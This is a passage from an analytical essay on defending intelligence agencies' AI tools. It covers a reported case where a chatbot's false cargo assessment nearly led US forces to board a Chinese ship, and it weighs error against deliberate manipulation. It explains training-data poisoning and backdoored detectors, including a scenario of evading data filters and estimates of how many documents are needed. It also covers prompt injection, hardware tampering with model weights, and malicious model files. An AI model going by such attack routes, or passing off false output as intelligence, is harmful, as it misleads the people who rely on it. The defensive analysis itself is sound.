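These doubts also support an argument about money. Hershkovitz himself describes methods for repairing poisoned models as immature and costly, and cites research in which detectors performed little better than chance. An agency that bought such tools today might get very little for its money. It could instead require analysts to open the original document before they issue a report, which takes some time but needs no new technology. Officials who overstate the threat could also do harm themselves if, as Hershkovitz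 argues, mere suspicion makes commanders hesitate or abandon useful systems.

This argument is strong against buying unproven detectors but weaker against the specific proposals above. Banerjee and Aarne ask for a pilot exercise with one or two companies, voluntary standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes under three managers. Such research would not obviously take money or time away from analysts' routine checks.

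### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported an incident that strongly supports those who consider AI error a more serious danger than manipulation. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

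Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the original intelligence, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many other outlets have carried the story, but those cited here all retell CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it. Some also exaggerate it. Engadget's *AI almost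 led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, and TechRadar's headline calls the suspected components nuclear arms.

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, which makes it hard to judge the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false", but misreading an ambiguous entry for industrial equipment would be a different failure from inventing the cargo. CNN also couldn't establish whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. That may not matter much, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products.

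Nobody in these accounts alleges manipulation. Hindustan Times comes closest when it says analysts have long feared a catastrophic miscalculation based on poor or corrupted data, but it doesn't suggest that anyone corrupted the data in this case. The accounts mention no search for planted sources, and an ordinary chatbot error is enough to explain the reported facts. Hershkovitz may be right that poisoning can pass for ordinary failure, but then an error alone isn't evidence of poisoning.

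The case supports the view that errors are more common than attacks. CNN's unnamed sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before, though they gave no numbers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a mistake comes to light more easily than a successful covert operation. Still, the writers who warn about attacks on intelligence analysis have not described a single case from inside an agency.

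The case also shows how an adversary could mislead commanders. Neither the analyst nor the commanders caught the chatbot's false output, which reached the commanders in the format they were used to trusting. An attacker who could make the chatbot produce the same output would not have had to deceive any of them directly. The chatbot drew partly on open sources, and anyone can publish a false shipping record or an invented news story about a particular vessel.

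The attacker would still have had to anticipate that an analyst would ask about this ship, get the chatbot to retrieve the planted page, and make that page outweigh whatever the signals intelligence contained. The incident shows what can happen once a false output exists, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to cause one.

### Would the same checks catch both?

People who put error first have a good reply. An official who checks the manifest and finds nothing about nuclear components will see that the claim is unsupported, whether it came from a hallucination or a planted article. An agency that requires careful sourcing, a second reader and clear labels on AI-generated text would therefore get some protection against attack as well. Hershkovitz similarly wants agencies to be able to trace their data to its origin, judge how far to trust it, and have a plan ready for when it turns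 out to be unreliable. These measures would also help against ordinary error.

The reply holds for many cases, and probably for most. It fails when an attacker does things that an error can't do.

An attacker can choose when an AI system fails, and a single timed failure is harder to catch than a recurring error. Suppose an agency rechecks one in twenty of its AI-assisted reports, chosen at random. If its chatbot regularly misreads manifests and spoils 200 reports a year, the chance that the agency misses all of them is less than one in 20,000. If a backdoor spoils only one report, the chance of missing it is 95 per cent, and the attacker can pick a day when nobody has time for extra checks. In the ship case, officials had just enough time to check, with aircraft already in the air.

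The agency could check every report that might lead to serious action, as officials eventually did with the ship, but this would miss false reports that make a threat look harmless. An attacker chooses what to falsify, and a state that smuggles weapons components wants its cargo to look harmless. Officials looked again because they were about to board a Chinese vessel. If the chatbot had reported that the ship was carrying machine tools, they would have had no operation to prepare and little reason to go back to the manifest.

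Random errors include both false alarms and false reassurance, though an agency is more likely to discover the false alarms. An attacker can aim for false reassurance every time, or pick a subject where checking is difficult. Hershkovitz gives the example of a model that classifies objects seen from or in space. People cannot easily check its classifications, so a poisoned model might go unchallenged for months.

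An attacker can also study the checks. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal employees' credentials at an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass them. They also use a calculation to show why even a very good filter may not be enough. Researchers have planted a backdoor in models with about 250 documents, or 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still less than 0.0003 per cent of the training data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

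The calculation assumes that a result from much smaller models holds at this size, which is uncertain. It also assumes that the filter has the same success rate against every document. This favors the defender, because an attacker who knew how the filter worked would write documents that it tended to miss. Human checks have the same weakness. If an agency requires two separate sources for a claim, an attacker who knows the rule can plant both.

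Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy models from several developers and have staff use one to check another. This should catch many ordinary errors and would help if an insider had corrupted one company's model. It would help much less against poisoned public web pages, since several models may have been trained on the same pages.

Ordinary verification therefore seems the better use of additional money, because it deals with errors that already occur and also stops the less careful attacks. Agencies still need to spend some money on defending against attacks specifically. An agency can't learn from its past mistakes how its checks would perform against someone who had studied them, so it needs people to play the attacker.

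The exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose would do this at AI companies, not where analysts work. Hershkovitz's recommendations are closer to the ship case because he wants wargames in which analysts and decision-makers receive plausible but unreliable AI outputs. Organisers could give one headquarters a false report of nuclear components and another a false report of machine tools, then see which of them checked the manifest.

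## How manipulation of AI differs from ordinary software security

An agency that decides to defend its AI will probably give the job to its network security staff. Whether that is enough depends on how closely an attack on a model resembles an attack on other software.

### The case for treating a model like any other file

A trained model is a file on a server. It depends on code libraries and chips, and people reach it through accounts and passwords. To edit the weights of an aircraft detector, an attacker must first get into the machine that holds them, and security staff have decades of practice at keeping intruders out of such machines. They can limit who may open the file, sign it so that later changes can be detected, install fixes for known flaws in the software around it, and monitor the logs for unusual activity.

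Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, give this view good support in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They point out that most attacks in the academic literature rely on calculations that may not be practical for real attackers. Someone who already has access to the network can often do more by ordinary intrusion. One of their examples is a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, and the standard installer gave the public copy priority. The package collected usernames and system files and sent them to the attackers. This method does not depend on the target being AI software and would have worked just as well on developers of other software,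 such as payroll systems.

Australia's government is also adapting its ordinary security rules to AI. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the December 2025 edition of the government's security manual substantially expanded its AI controls, which now cover the integrity of models and training data, performance monitoring and role-based access.

### What the guidance on AI data would stop

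The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand cyber agencies, applies ordinary controls to the data that AI systems learn from and use. It covers three risks: bad data from the supply chain, maliciously modified data, and ordinary drift as the world changes. The agencies recommend ten steps, several of which use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does.

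| Step | What it stops |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from | Data from unknown uploaders; staff can also trace a bad image to its source later |
| 2. Check hashes in storage and in transit | Unnoticed changes after the first hash |
| 3. Sign datasets and every revision | Changes by anyone without a signing key |
| 4. Process data on trusted infrastructure | Tampering while a computer is working on the data |
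| 5. Classify data and control access | Reading or editing by staff who have no need to |
| 6. Encrypt data | Reading by someone who intercepts or steals it |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Attacks on a device's encryption |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Recovery of personal or secret details |
| 9. Delete data securely | Recovery of data from discarded drives |
| 10. Repeat risk assessments | Defences that fall out of date |

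Steps 6 to 9 mostly protect secrecy. They would hinder a spy who wanted to read an agency's training images, but a rival air force that wants the agency's AI to miscount its bombers doesn't need to read them. Federated learning, a technique under step 8, might even help the rival, because any participant in the joint training can submit a corrupt update.

Steps 2 and 3 protect data only after someone calculates the first hash or signature. How much this matters depends on the data's source. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and put up a different picture, so people who download the collection later get something its curator never saw. The agencies call this split-view poisoning. Hashes deal with it well because the curator publishes one for each picture, and downloaders discard any picture that no longer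 matches.

Wikipedia is harder to protect because its pages change all the time. It takes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a snapshot, leaving no time for anyone to correct it. A hash check would not detect the edit, because the hash is computed from a snapshot that already contains it. The agencies suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for people to review them. They admit that this relies on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit, and that some edits may look valid to a person but still affect a model.

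Pages that a developer gathers from the open web have no curator and no original version to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This gives an attacker more work but doesn't establish that the caption is true. The agencies call filtering training data on this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

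The agencies' rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack is that a gradual decline is more likely to be drift, and a sudden, large change is more likely to be an attack. Their own examples show how easily this rule could mislead. They list a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, but that could disrupt a model's outputs overnight. A backdoor that hides one type of aircraft on one day might not change the overall accuracy figures at all.

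### What the guidance on the supply chain would stop

The NSA also co-signed the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) and posted it on 13 March 2026. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, had published the guidance alone in October 2025, then revised it with seven foreign partners. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

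The main advice on training data that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners added in March was that organisations should quarantine outside data on isolated machines and scan it before copying it to internal systems. This should keep malicious files off the network and catch crude poisoning, but the partners warn that poisoning is hard to detect when someone has corrupted the data at its source.

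For models, they recommend a registry of approved versions, which would stop an intruder from quietly swapping in another one. They also recommend performance tests before use and at intervals afterwards. These should reveal a model whose behaviour has changed, unless someone has also tampered with the reference data the agency uses to check the detector's counts.

The rest of the partners' advice is standard IT security. For software, they advise malware scans, a list of every component, and "least privilege", which means giving each program only the permissions it needs. Least privilege would have limited what the false PyTorch package could read. They tell organisations to treat AI infrastructure and hardware like any other technology, with signed drivers, checks on the code that starts each machine, and a separate network for managing servers. For third-party services, they recommend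 vetting suppliers and writing security duties and audit rights into contracts.

The partners also say that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but the revision made their evidence harder to assess. In October the Australian Signals Directorate cited research in which about 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March edition changed this to "several organisations". It also removed percentages from a passage on data leaks, so the change may reflect a preference for vaguer wording rather than new doubts about the figure.

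### Where the resemblance ends

The guidance deals well with tampering after someone has recorded a trustworthy original. Attacks on what a model learns or reads often happen before that point or leave no original to compare with. Six differences follow from how these systems work.

| | Ordinary software | A trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | Developers can write a specification and test against it | Testers have only labelled examples |
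| Where the flaw lies | In code that a reviewer can read | Spread through weights that nobody can read as rules |
| Data and instructions | Developers can keep them apart | A language model processes both as one stream |
| Access the attacker needs | Usually a way to get code or commands into the system | Sometimes only a web page or a pot of paint |
| Repair | A patch to the faulty lines | Sometimes clean data and new training |
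| Visible damage | Often a crash, an odd login or a missing file | A plausible wrong answer |

The lack of a specification causes the most trouble. If a payroll program pays a clerk twice, an accountant can point to the rule it broke. The aircraft detector has no such rule, so a tester shows it some labelled photographs and counts its mistakes. A poisoned detector will pass this test if the photographs don't include the new bomber. It will also pass if the tester took the labels from the same poisoned collection, because they will contain the same error the detector learned.

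### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose a contractor trains an aircraft detector for the agency on a public collection of aerial photographs. Months earlier, the rival air force uploaded 300 pictures of its new bomber to that collection, all labelled as transport aircraft. After training, the contractor saves the weights in a file, calculates the file's hash, and signs the hash with a private key that only it holds.

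The agency downloads the file, recalculates the hash and gets the same value. It then verifies the signature with the contractor's public key. A malware scan finds nothing, since the file contains only numbers. The detector gets 970 of 1,000 test photographs right, but none of the 1,000 shows the new bomber. The agency adds the model to its registry, and a week later the detector reports twelve transports on the apron.

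Every check gave a correct result. The signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the contractor signed it and that the signer held the contractor's key, but it doesn't prove anything about what the model learned. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly warn that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and don't reveal changes made before publication.

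Signing the photographs as well would not solve the problem, because the collection's curators would sign whatever they had received, including the mislabelled bombers. The NSA and its partners also want suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing "known" to be compromised, but the contractor, unaware of the mislabelling, could honestly do so. Another recommended control is the reproducible build, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can create the model themselves and compare the results. This could expose a contractor who had edited the weights after training, but an agency that repeated the training on the same photographs would reproduce the same fault.

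A signed program can contain malicious code too, so a signature doesn't prove that ordinary software is safe. But a reviewer who distrusts a program can read its source code and may find the malicious line. The detector has no line of code that makes it call this bomber a transport, and researchers are still working on ways to find such associations in a model's weights. If somebody later discovers the mislabelled photographs, an agency with good records can look up every model whose developers used them.

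### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the usual cure

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a careless developer inserts whatever a visitor types into a search box directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL that retrieves the database's contents. This is called SQL injection, and many security professionals assume that prompt injection works in much the same way. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

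Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed query with placeholders for the visitor's text, and the database never interprets that text as a command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. A language model has no such placeholders, since it only predicts the next token of one continuous text. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent these attacks completely.

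He prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but he considers language models permanently open to confusion, so he wants designers to limit what a confused model can do. He favors a rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that a stranger would not get. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly.

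This advice works better for a model that takes actions than for one that writes summaries. Suppose the agency removes every tool from the model that reads the local news story about the airfield. The model can no longer send an email or delete a file, but it can still leave the bombers out of its summary, which is all the attacker wanted. The logs would contain no failed tool use either. An agency could adapt the rule by rating a summary no more credible than its least reliable source. That would be awkward, because almost any summary that drew on the open web would get a low rating.

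David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Not using one is the only measure he proposes that removes the danger.

### Access, repair and the look of the damage

Like manipulation of AI, an ordinary software attack can succeed without a break-in. The victims of the false PyTorch package installed it themselves. But the attackers still had to get working code onto the victims' machines, where a scanner might have found it. An air force that paints its aircraft's wings to fool an image-recognition model sends no code, because the agency's own satellite takes the picture, and there is nothing wrong with the file.

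AI and ordinary software differ more sharply in how they are repaired. When developers find a flaw in an ordinary program, they change the faulty lines and issue a patch. For poisoned training data, the NSA and its partners suggest outnumbering the bad examples with good ones, but note that this works only during training. Their supply-chain guidance adds that deleting some of a model's weights or fine-tuning it further may disrupt some attacks, though this often makes the model perform worse. Otherwise the developer has to remove the bad data and train again, which requires knowing which data was bad. An agency that bought its language model would also need the supplier to agree to retrain it.

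The damage is also likely to appear in the system's output rather than in the strange logins, unusual traffic and missing files that security staff look for. A poisoned detector produces none of those signs. It reports a wrong count of twelve transports in the same format as last month's correct count. The analyst, or a colleague who knows the rival's air force, is better placed to notice the error, but may not think of it as a security matter. Smith and Ingram argue that traditional assessments often overlook a change in what attackers want. Intruders used to aim for more privileges and a route to other machines, but now they might only want the system to produce more false alarms or lose some accuracy.

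### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder could use a familiar kind of hardware attack to change a model's answers. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN article carried by Scripps News, reports that the researchers remotely tampered with the weights of a model on an Nvidia computing platform and vastly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The article doesn't give the probability of an invasion before or after the tampering, so readers can't judge how large the change was.

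While a model is running, its weights are in the computer's memory. Some data-centre servers contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small separate computer that takes over networking and security work from the main one. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change the main computer's memory directly. The attacker could therefore change the weights without altering the model file on disk, and the file's hash and signature would still be valid.

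The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either the DPU or a baseboard management controller, another small computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be switched off, and the attacker needs some technical skill, though AI agents can supply much of it. After that, according to Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. Eclypsium believes that states such as China, Russia and the United States could carry it out. An agency that had followed the March guidance and put its management controllers on a separate network would have made the necessary network access much harder to get.

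Nvidia took part in the research, but a spokesperson told CNN that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know about, and that strong memory protections block the attack. Eclypsium answered that the protections depend on how people configure and use them, which is compatible with Nvidia's statement. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible and familiar. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, called the attacks fundamentally the same as any others that use direct access to memory. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology described a "pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure".

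In the conference talk *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes taking over an Nvidia data processing unit (DPU) and using it to attack the host computer's memory. Researchers have also altered a model's weights by electrically disturbing a graphics chip's memory, a method they call GPUHammer. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the team needed to flip only one bit in the exponent of a weight, which changes the weight's size enormously. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*, this cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to under 1 per cent. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier (2026) describes a later, related attack that gave the attacker full control of the host machine.

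An analyst would soon stop using a detector that was wrong 99 times out of 100. Eclypsium's result is more worrying for intelligence work because the model still gave a usable answer on a sensitive subject, and the answer was wrong in the direction the researchers chose. But someone with this much access could also read whatever passed through the server's memory. Changing an estimate would put that access at risk, so a hostile service would probably do it only if it valued the wrong answer more than being able to keep reading.

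Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the findings. The firm's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), says traditional security controls do not detect the compromise, and it appears on a website that advertises the firm's protection for AI infrastructure. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) promotes monitoring that finds backdoors "that evade traditional security tools". Some coverage also describes the danger more broadly than the attack's conditions justify. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) says that compromising any one hardware component could let an adversary change a model's weights. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells the hardware, so the best guide is the two outside experts, who thought the attack was real but gained access by an old method.

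### Malicious code in shared model files

Criminals have also done the reverse, using AI models to deliver ordinary malware. Many developers share models on Hugging Face, a public platform, often in a format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs as soon as someone loads the model. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the platform in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still on it in early 2025 despite new safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a subtler method, in which attackers hide pieces of code among the model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

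A model of this kind might count aircraft perfectly and still do harm, because the code can steal passwords or open the network to an intruder, much as an infected spreadsheet would. The defences are also conventional. Developers can use file formats that store only numbers, or load a file in a mode that ignores everything except the weights. The directorate and its partners say such methods rarely have significant drawbacks. Smith and Ingram are less optimistic, and say the problem persists because of a limited choice of formats and developers who care more about performance than security. They also note that Keras, another popular toolkit, added a safe mode but doesn't apply it to older files, so an attacker can bypass the protection by supplying a file from an older version.

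A format that stores only numbers would have made no difference to the contractor's detector, because the numbers themselves were the problem.

### Which controls carry over

Access control, patching, safe file formats, memory protection and separate management networks apply to AI systems almost unchanged. So do signatures, as long as nobody assumes they prove more than they do. Together, these measures can stop an intruder from editing the weights or replacing the model, and they would block Eclypsium's route if staff had switched them on. People who see little difference between AI and other software are right about these attacks, and an agency would be wrong to neglect these measures in favour of exotic defences.

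Other controls need adapting. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that its owner can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials* reports that CISA and its partners published a voluntary version for AI in May 2026. To be useful against poisoning, the list has to cover training data as well as code. Acceptance tests need to include the particular aircraft, faces or phrases that an adversary would most like a model to get wrong, with labels from a source that the developer didn't use. Monitoring has to cover analysts' doubts about the model's answers as well as computer logs, and an incident response plan has to specify what analysts will use while the model is being retrained.

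Some ordinary security controls have no counterpart for AI yet. Nobody can review a model's weights as a programmer reviews code, separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does, or reliably patch a false association out of a trained model. Agencies have to use partial substitutes. Banerjee and Aarne, as well as the NSA and its partners, suggest checking several models against one another, but this costs more and does little if the models share poisoned training data.

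## The view that this is deception and belongs to counterintelligence

Intelligence services dealt with corrupted human sources long before AI models existed. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating hostile intelligence services, includes finding out whether an agency's own sources are secretly under enemy control. On one view, a manipulated model is more like such a source than like a broken program, so the officers who vet human agents should help deal with it.

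A doubled source is an agent whom the other side has turned and who keeps reporting to his original handlers under its direction. Most of his reports have to be accurate, or the handlers would drop him. A backdoored aircraft detector also builds up a record of accuracy until its trigger appears. An ordinary software bug produces wrong answers too, but they don't favour anyone in particular.

A counterintelligence officer who learns that a source is secretly working for the enemy wants to know what the enemy was trying to make the agency believe, how long the deception has gone on, and which past assessments relied on the source, whereas an engineer who finds a bug fixes it and moves on. The officer's answers can be valuable in themselves. For example, if someone has rigged a detector to miss one type of bomber, that bomber is probably the aircraft the rival air force most wants to hide.

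*Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's dissertation, comes close to this view. It follows attacks through successive stages of intelligence work, from fooling a drone's image recognition to misleading a team of an analyst and a generative model. It argues that research on intelligence work and research on attacks against AI rarely overlap. The term "counter-AI", which the former CIA official uses in the Cipher Brief essay, also echoes counterintelligence, though most of the remedies the essay proposes are security engineering and red teams.

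### Hiding, showing and confirming

*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) distinguishes denial, which hides the truth, from deception, which plants a falsehood. A deceiver usually needs both, since a false story fails if the target can see the truth. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, credits a 1982 paper by the historian Barton Whaley with dividing deception into six tricks. The first three in the table hide something real and the other three show something false.

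| Trick | What the deceiver does | How it might work on the airfield's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | A pattern on the wings stops the detector from finding the bombers |
| Repackaging | Disguises it as something else | Mislabelled training photographs make the detector call them transports |
| Dazzling | Buries it in confusion | Thousands of urgent-looking posts push the key image down the triage list |
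| Mimicking | Makes one thing look like another | Cheap dummies at a second base register as bombers |
| Inventing | Creates something that never existed | A dozen web pages describe an air show |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Staged activity at a distant port takes the top places on the triage list |

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied experimental psychology to deception and concluded that it is far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change the target's mind. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, and they explain away whatever doesn't fit. In one wartime case, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, hoping this would make its other turned agents look more reliable. However blatantly he behaved, the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal.

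Heuer supports the point with Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and the deceiver exploited the target's preconceptions in 79 per cent of the cases. Some warning was available to the victim every time. Godson and Wirtz cite Whaley for a success rate of 83 per cent across a larger set of 230 campaigns. Both rates probably overstate the chance that a new attempt will succeed because, as Heuer notes, historians pay more attention to deceptions that worked.

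Godson and Wirtz also write that a deceiver needs a coherent plan, an understanding of how the target thinks, and control of channels that reach the target. Feedback on how the target has interpreted the false information also helps. Without it, the deceiver can't adjust a story that isn't working, and may base an operation on a lie the target didn't believe.

### How India hid its nuclear tests

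In late 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of India's Pokhran range. The US ambassador protested and, when Indian officials asked how he knew, showed them the images. India suspended the preparations. But Clark (2021) explains in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that India had learned which signs the analysts looked for.

In 1998 Indian teams worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spots by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore fatigues to pass for maintenance troops. At a missile range more than a thousand miles away, India prepared to test a minor air-defence missile but moved in extra equipment to make it look like a ballistic missile test.

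The tests on 11 May surprised Washington, and accounts differ on why. Clark reports that American satellites were focused on the missile range, with little or no coverage of Pokhran. The National Security Archive says satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that the first clear signs emerged the night before, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, also blames the analysts' habit of discounting moves they thought irrational, although India's new governing party had campaigned on a nuclear weapons option. The concealment was skilful, but American assumptions and a shortage of analysts also helped it succeed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said that agencies left "an awful lot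 of stuff on the cutting room floor" unseen.

### When a machine reads first

An agency would now give that unread pile to a model, which changes what a deceiver has to do. India had to fool people who knew what a test site looked like. A model responds to patterns it learned in training, without assumptions about Indian politics or any sense that a scene is odd, so a disguise that works on it can look absurd to anyone who opens the image.

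The deceiver must still convince the analyst to accept the output, so Heuer's point about expectations applies again. If a base has always had four bombers, an analyst will accept a count of four but might double-check a count of zero. Leaving something out can be even safer for the deceiver. Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists gave people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, with parts missing from one group's version. Even experts overlooked gaps that should have been easy to spot. An analyst working down a triage list is in the same position with an image that never reached the top.

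The biggest change is that an air force with a stolen copy of the detector could test its camouflage beforehand. India's planners knew what American analysts looked for but had no way to try their camouflage on an analyst first.

But a successful rehearsal doesn't confirm that the trick worked on the real target. The air force won't know whether the agency has changed its detector, whether somebody opened the image anyway, or whether analysts believed the count. It would have to infer this from the other government's behavior. Godson and Wirtz therefore advise agencies to examine what a deceiver could learn from official statements and actions. An agency that announces which commercial model it uses would repeat the ambassador's mistake on a larger scale.

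### Two sources that are really one

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) advises planners that a false story must be credible, consistent, simple and verifiable from other sources. Language models make the last requirement easier to meet. Suppose the airfield's owner plants a page about an air show. The analyst finds the page, then asks her language model why the bombers are there. The model retrieves the same page and answers that they came for the air show. She appears to have two sources, but both rely on the planted page. Hershkovitz sees this danger in public sources that people and models share.

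A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the chance of seeing it if a claim is true by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a source reports an air show in 80 per cent of cases where there is one and 20 per cent of cases where there isn't, which gives a ratio of 4. The analyst initially puts the chance of an air show at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. One report multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50 per cent. A second, independent report multiplies them by 4 again, which makes them 4 to 1 and raises the probability to 80 per cent.

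If the model merely repeated the page, its agreement was certain once the page existed, so it adds no evidence. The combined ratio is still 4 and the probability still 50 per cent.

The analyst often won't know whether the reports share an origin. If she thinks it equally likely that they do or don't, she has to average the two cases. Both sources would report the air show 72 per cent of the time if it were real (the average of 64 and 80) and 12 per cent of the time if it weren't (the average of 4 and 20). The ratio is 6, which gives a probability of 60 per cent. This is much closer to the probability she would get from one source than from two independent ones, because sources with a common origin agree on a falsehood far more often than independent sources do.

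Analysts are unlikely to make this correction instinctively. Heuer reports that people have more confidence in conclusions drawn from a little consistent evidence than from a larger body with some contradictions. The error can also spread inside the agency. If the analyst's report goes into the document store, a colleague's model may later retrieve it and cite it as a third source for the air show.

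### What a possible compromise does to the evidence

An analyst can allow for the possibility that a tool is compromised without having to prove it. Suppose a tool uses shipping records to flag cargoes that may contain weapons parts. It flags 90 per cent of cargoes that contain them and 10 per cent of those that don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the analyst initially put the probability that a cargo contained weapons parts at 20 per cent, a flag would raise the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, and the probability to 69 per cent.

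Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an adversary forces a "yes" whatever the cargo. The chance of a "yes" is then:

- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91 if the parts are there
- 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 if they aren't

The ratio falls to about 4.8 and the result to about 54 per cent. A small chance of interference nearly halves the strength of the evidence, because it almost doubles the rate of false alarms and hardly affects the rate of true ones. If the chance of interference is 50 per cent, the ratio is about 1.7, and a "yes" raises the analyst's estimate only from 20 to 30 per cent.

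A smuggler would want the tool to output "no". The same method, again starting from 20 per cent, gives the probability that the parts are aboard after either output.

| Chance that an adversary forces the answer | After a "yes" that may be forced | After a "no" that may be forced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 3% |
| 10% | 54% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |

If there were an even chance that someone had forced a "no", an analyst who trusted it completely would put the risk at less than a quarter of its proper level. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody outside the agencies can say how likely it is that an adversary controls a particular tool, though 10 per cent seems high for routine work.

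Heuer explains that people handle this sort of doubt badly because they tend to judge a source either reliable or unreliable, and then treat an accepted report as certain. An analyst who decides that the tool is probably sound would use the full ratio of 9, or even forget that its answer could be wrong, while one who decides it is probably compromised would ignore it.

### How an analyst would work differently

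Network security staff investigating a suspicious output ask who had access to the system. A counterintelligence officer also asks who gains from the output. If a detector reports no bombers on an airfield's parking apron, the obvious beneficiary is the air force that owns them, so somebody should look at the image. The answer is weak evidence of deception, since many honest mistakes also benefit somebody, but asking is an easy way to choose what to check. Clark suggests extra care when an opponent knows a lot about how an agency collects information, and when a government gives an assurance about what it will or won't do.

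Before counting a model's agreement as support, the analyst should find the passages it retrieved and trace each one to whoever first published it. Several endnotes may lead back to one press release. If the model answered from its training alone, there may be nothing to trace, and its agreement should count for little on any subject where she has been reading the same public sources.

Godson and Wirtz recommend that agencies rate technical collection the way they already rate human sources, including how far an adversary may have compromised it. An agency could rate each AI model similarly, with a separate rating for each subject. A detector might get a high rating for lorries but a low one for a bomber if the bomber's owner supplied some of the training photographs.

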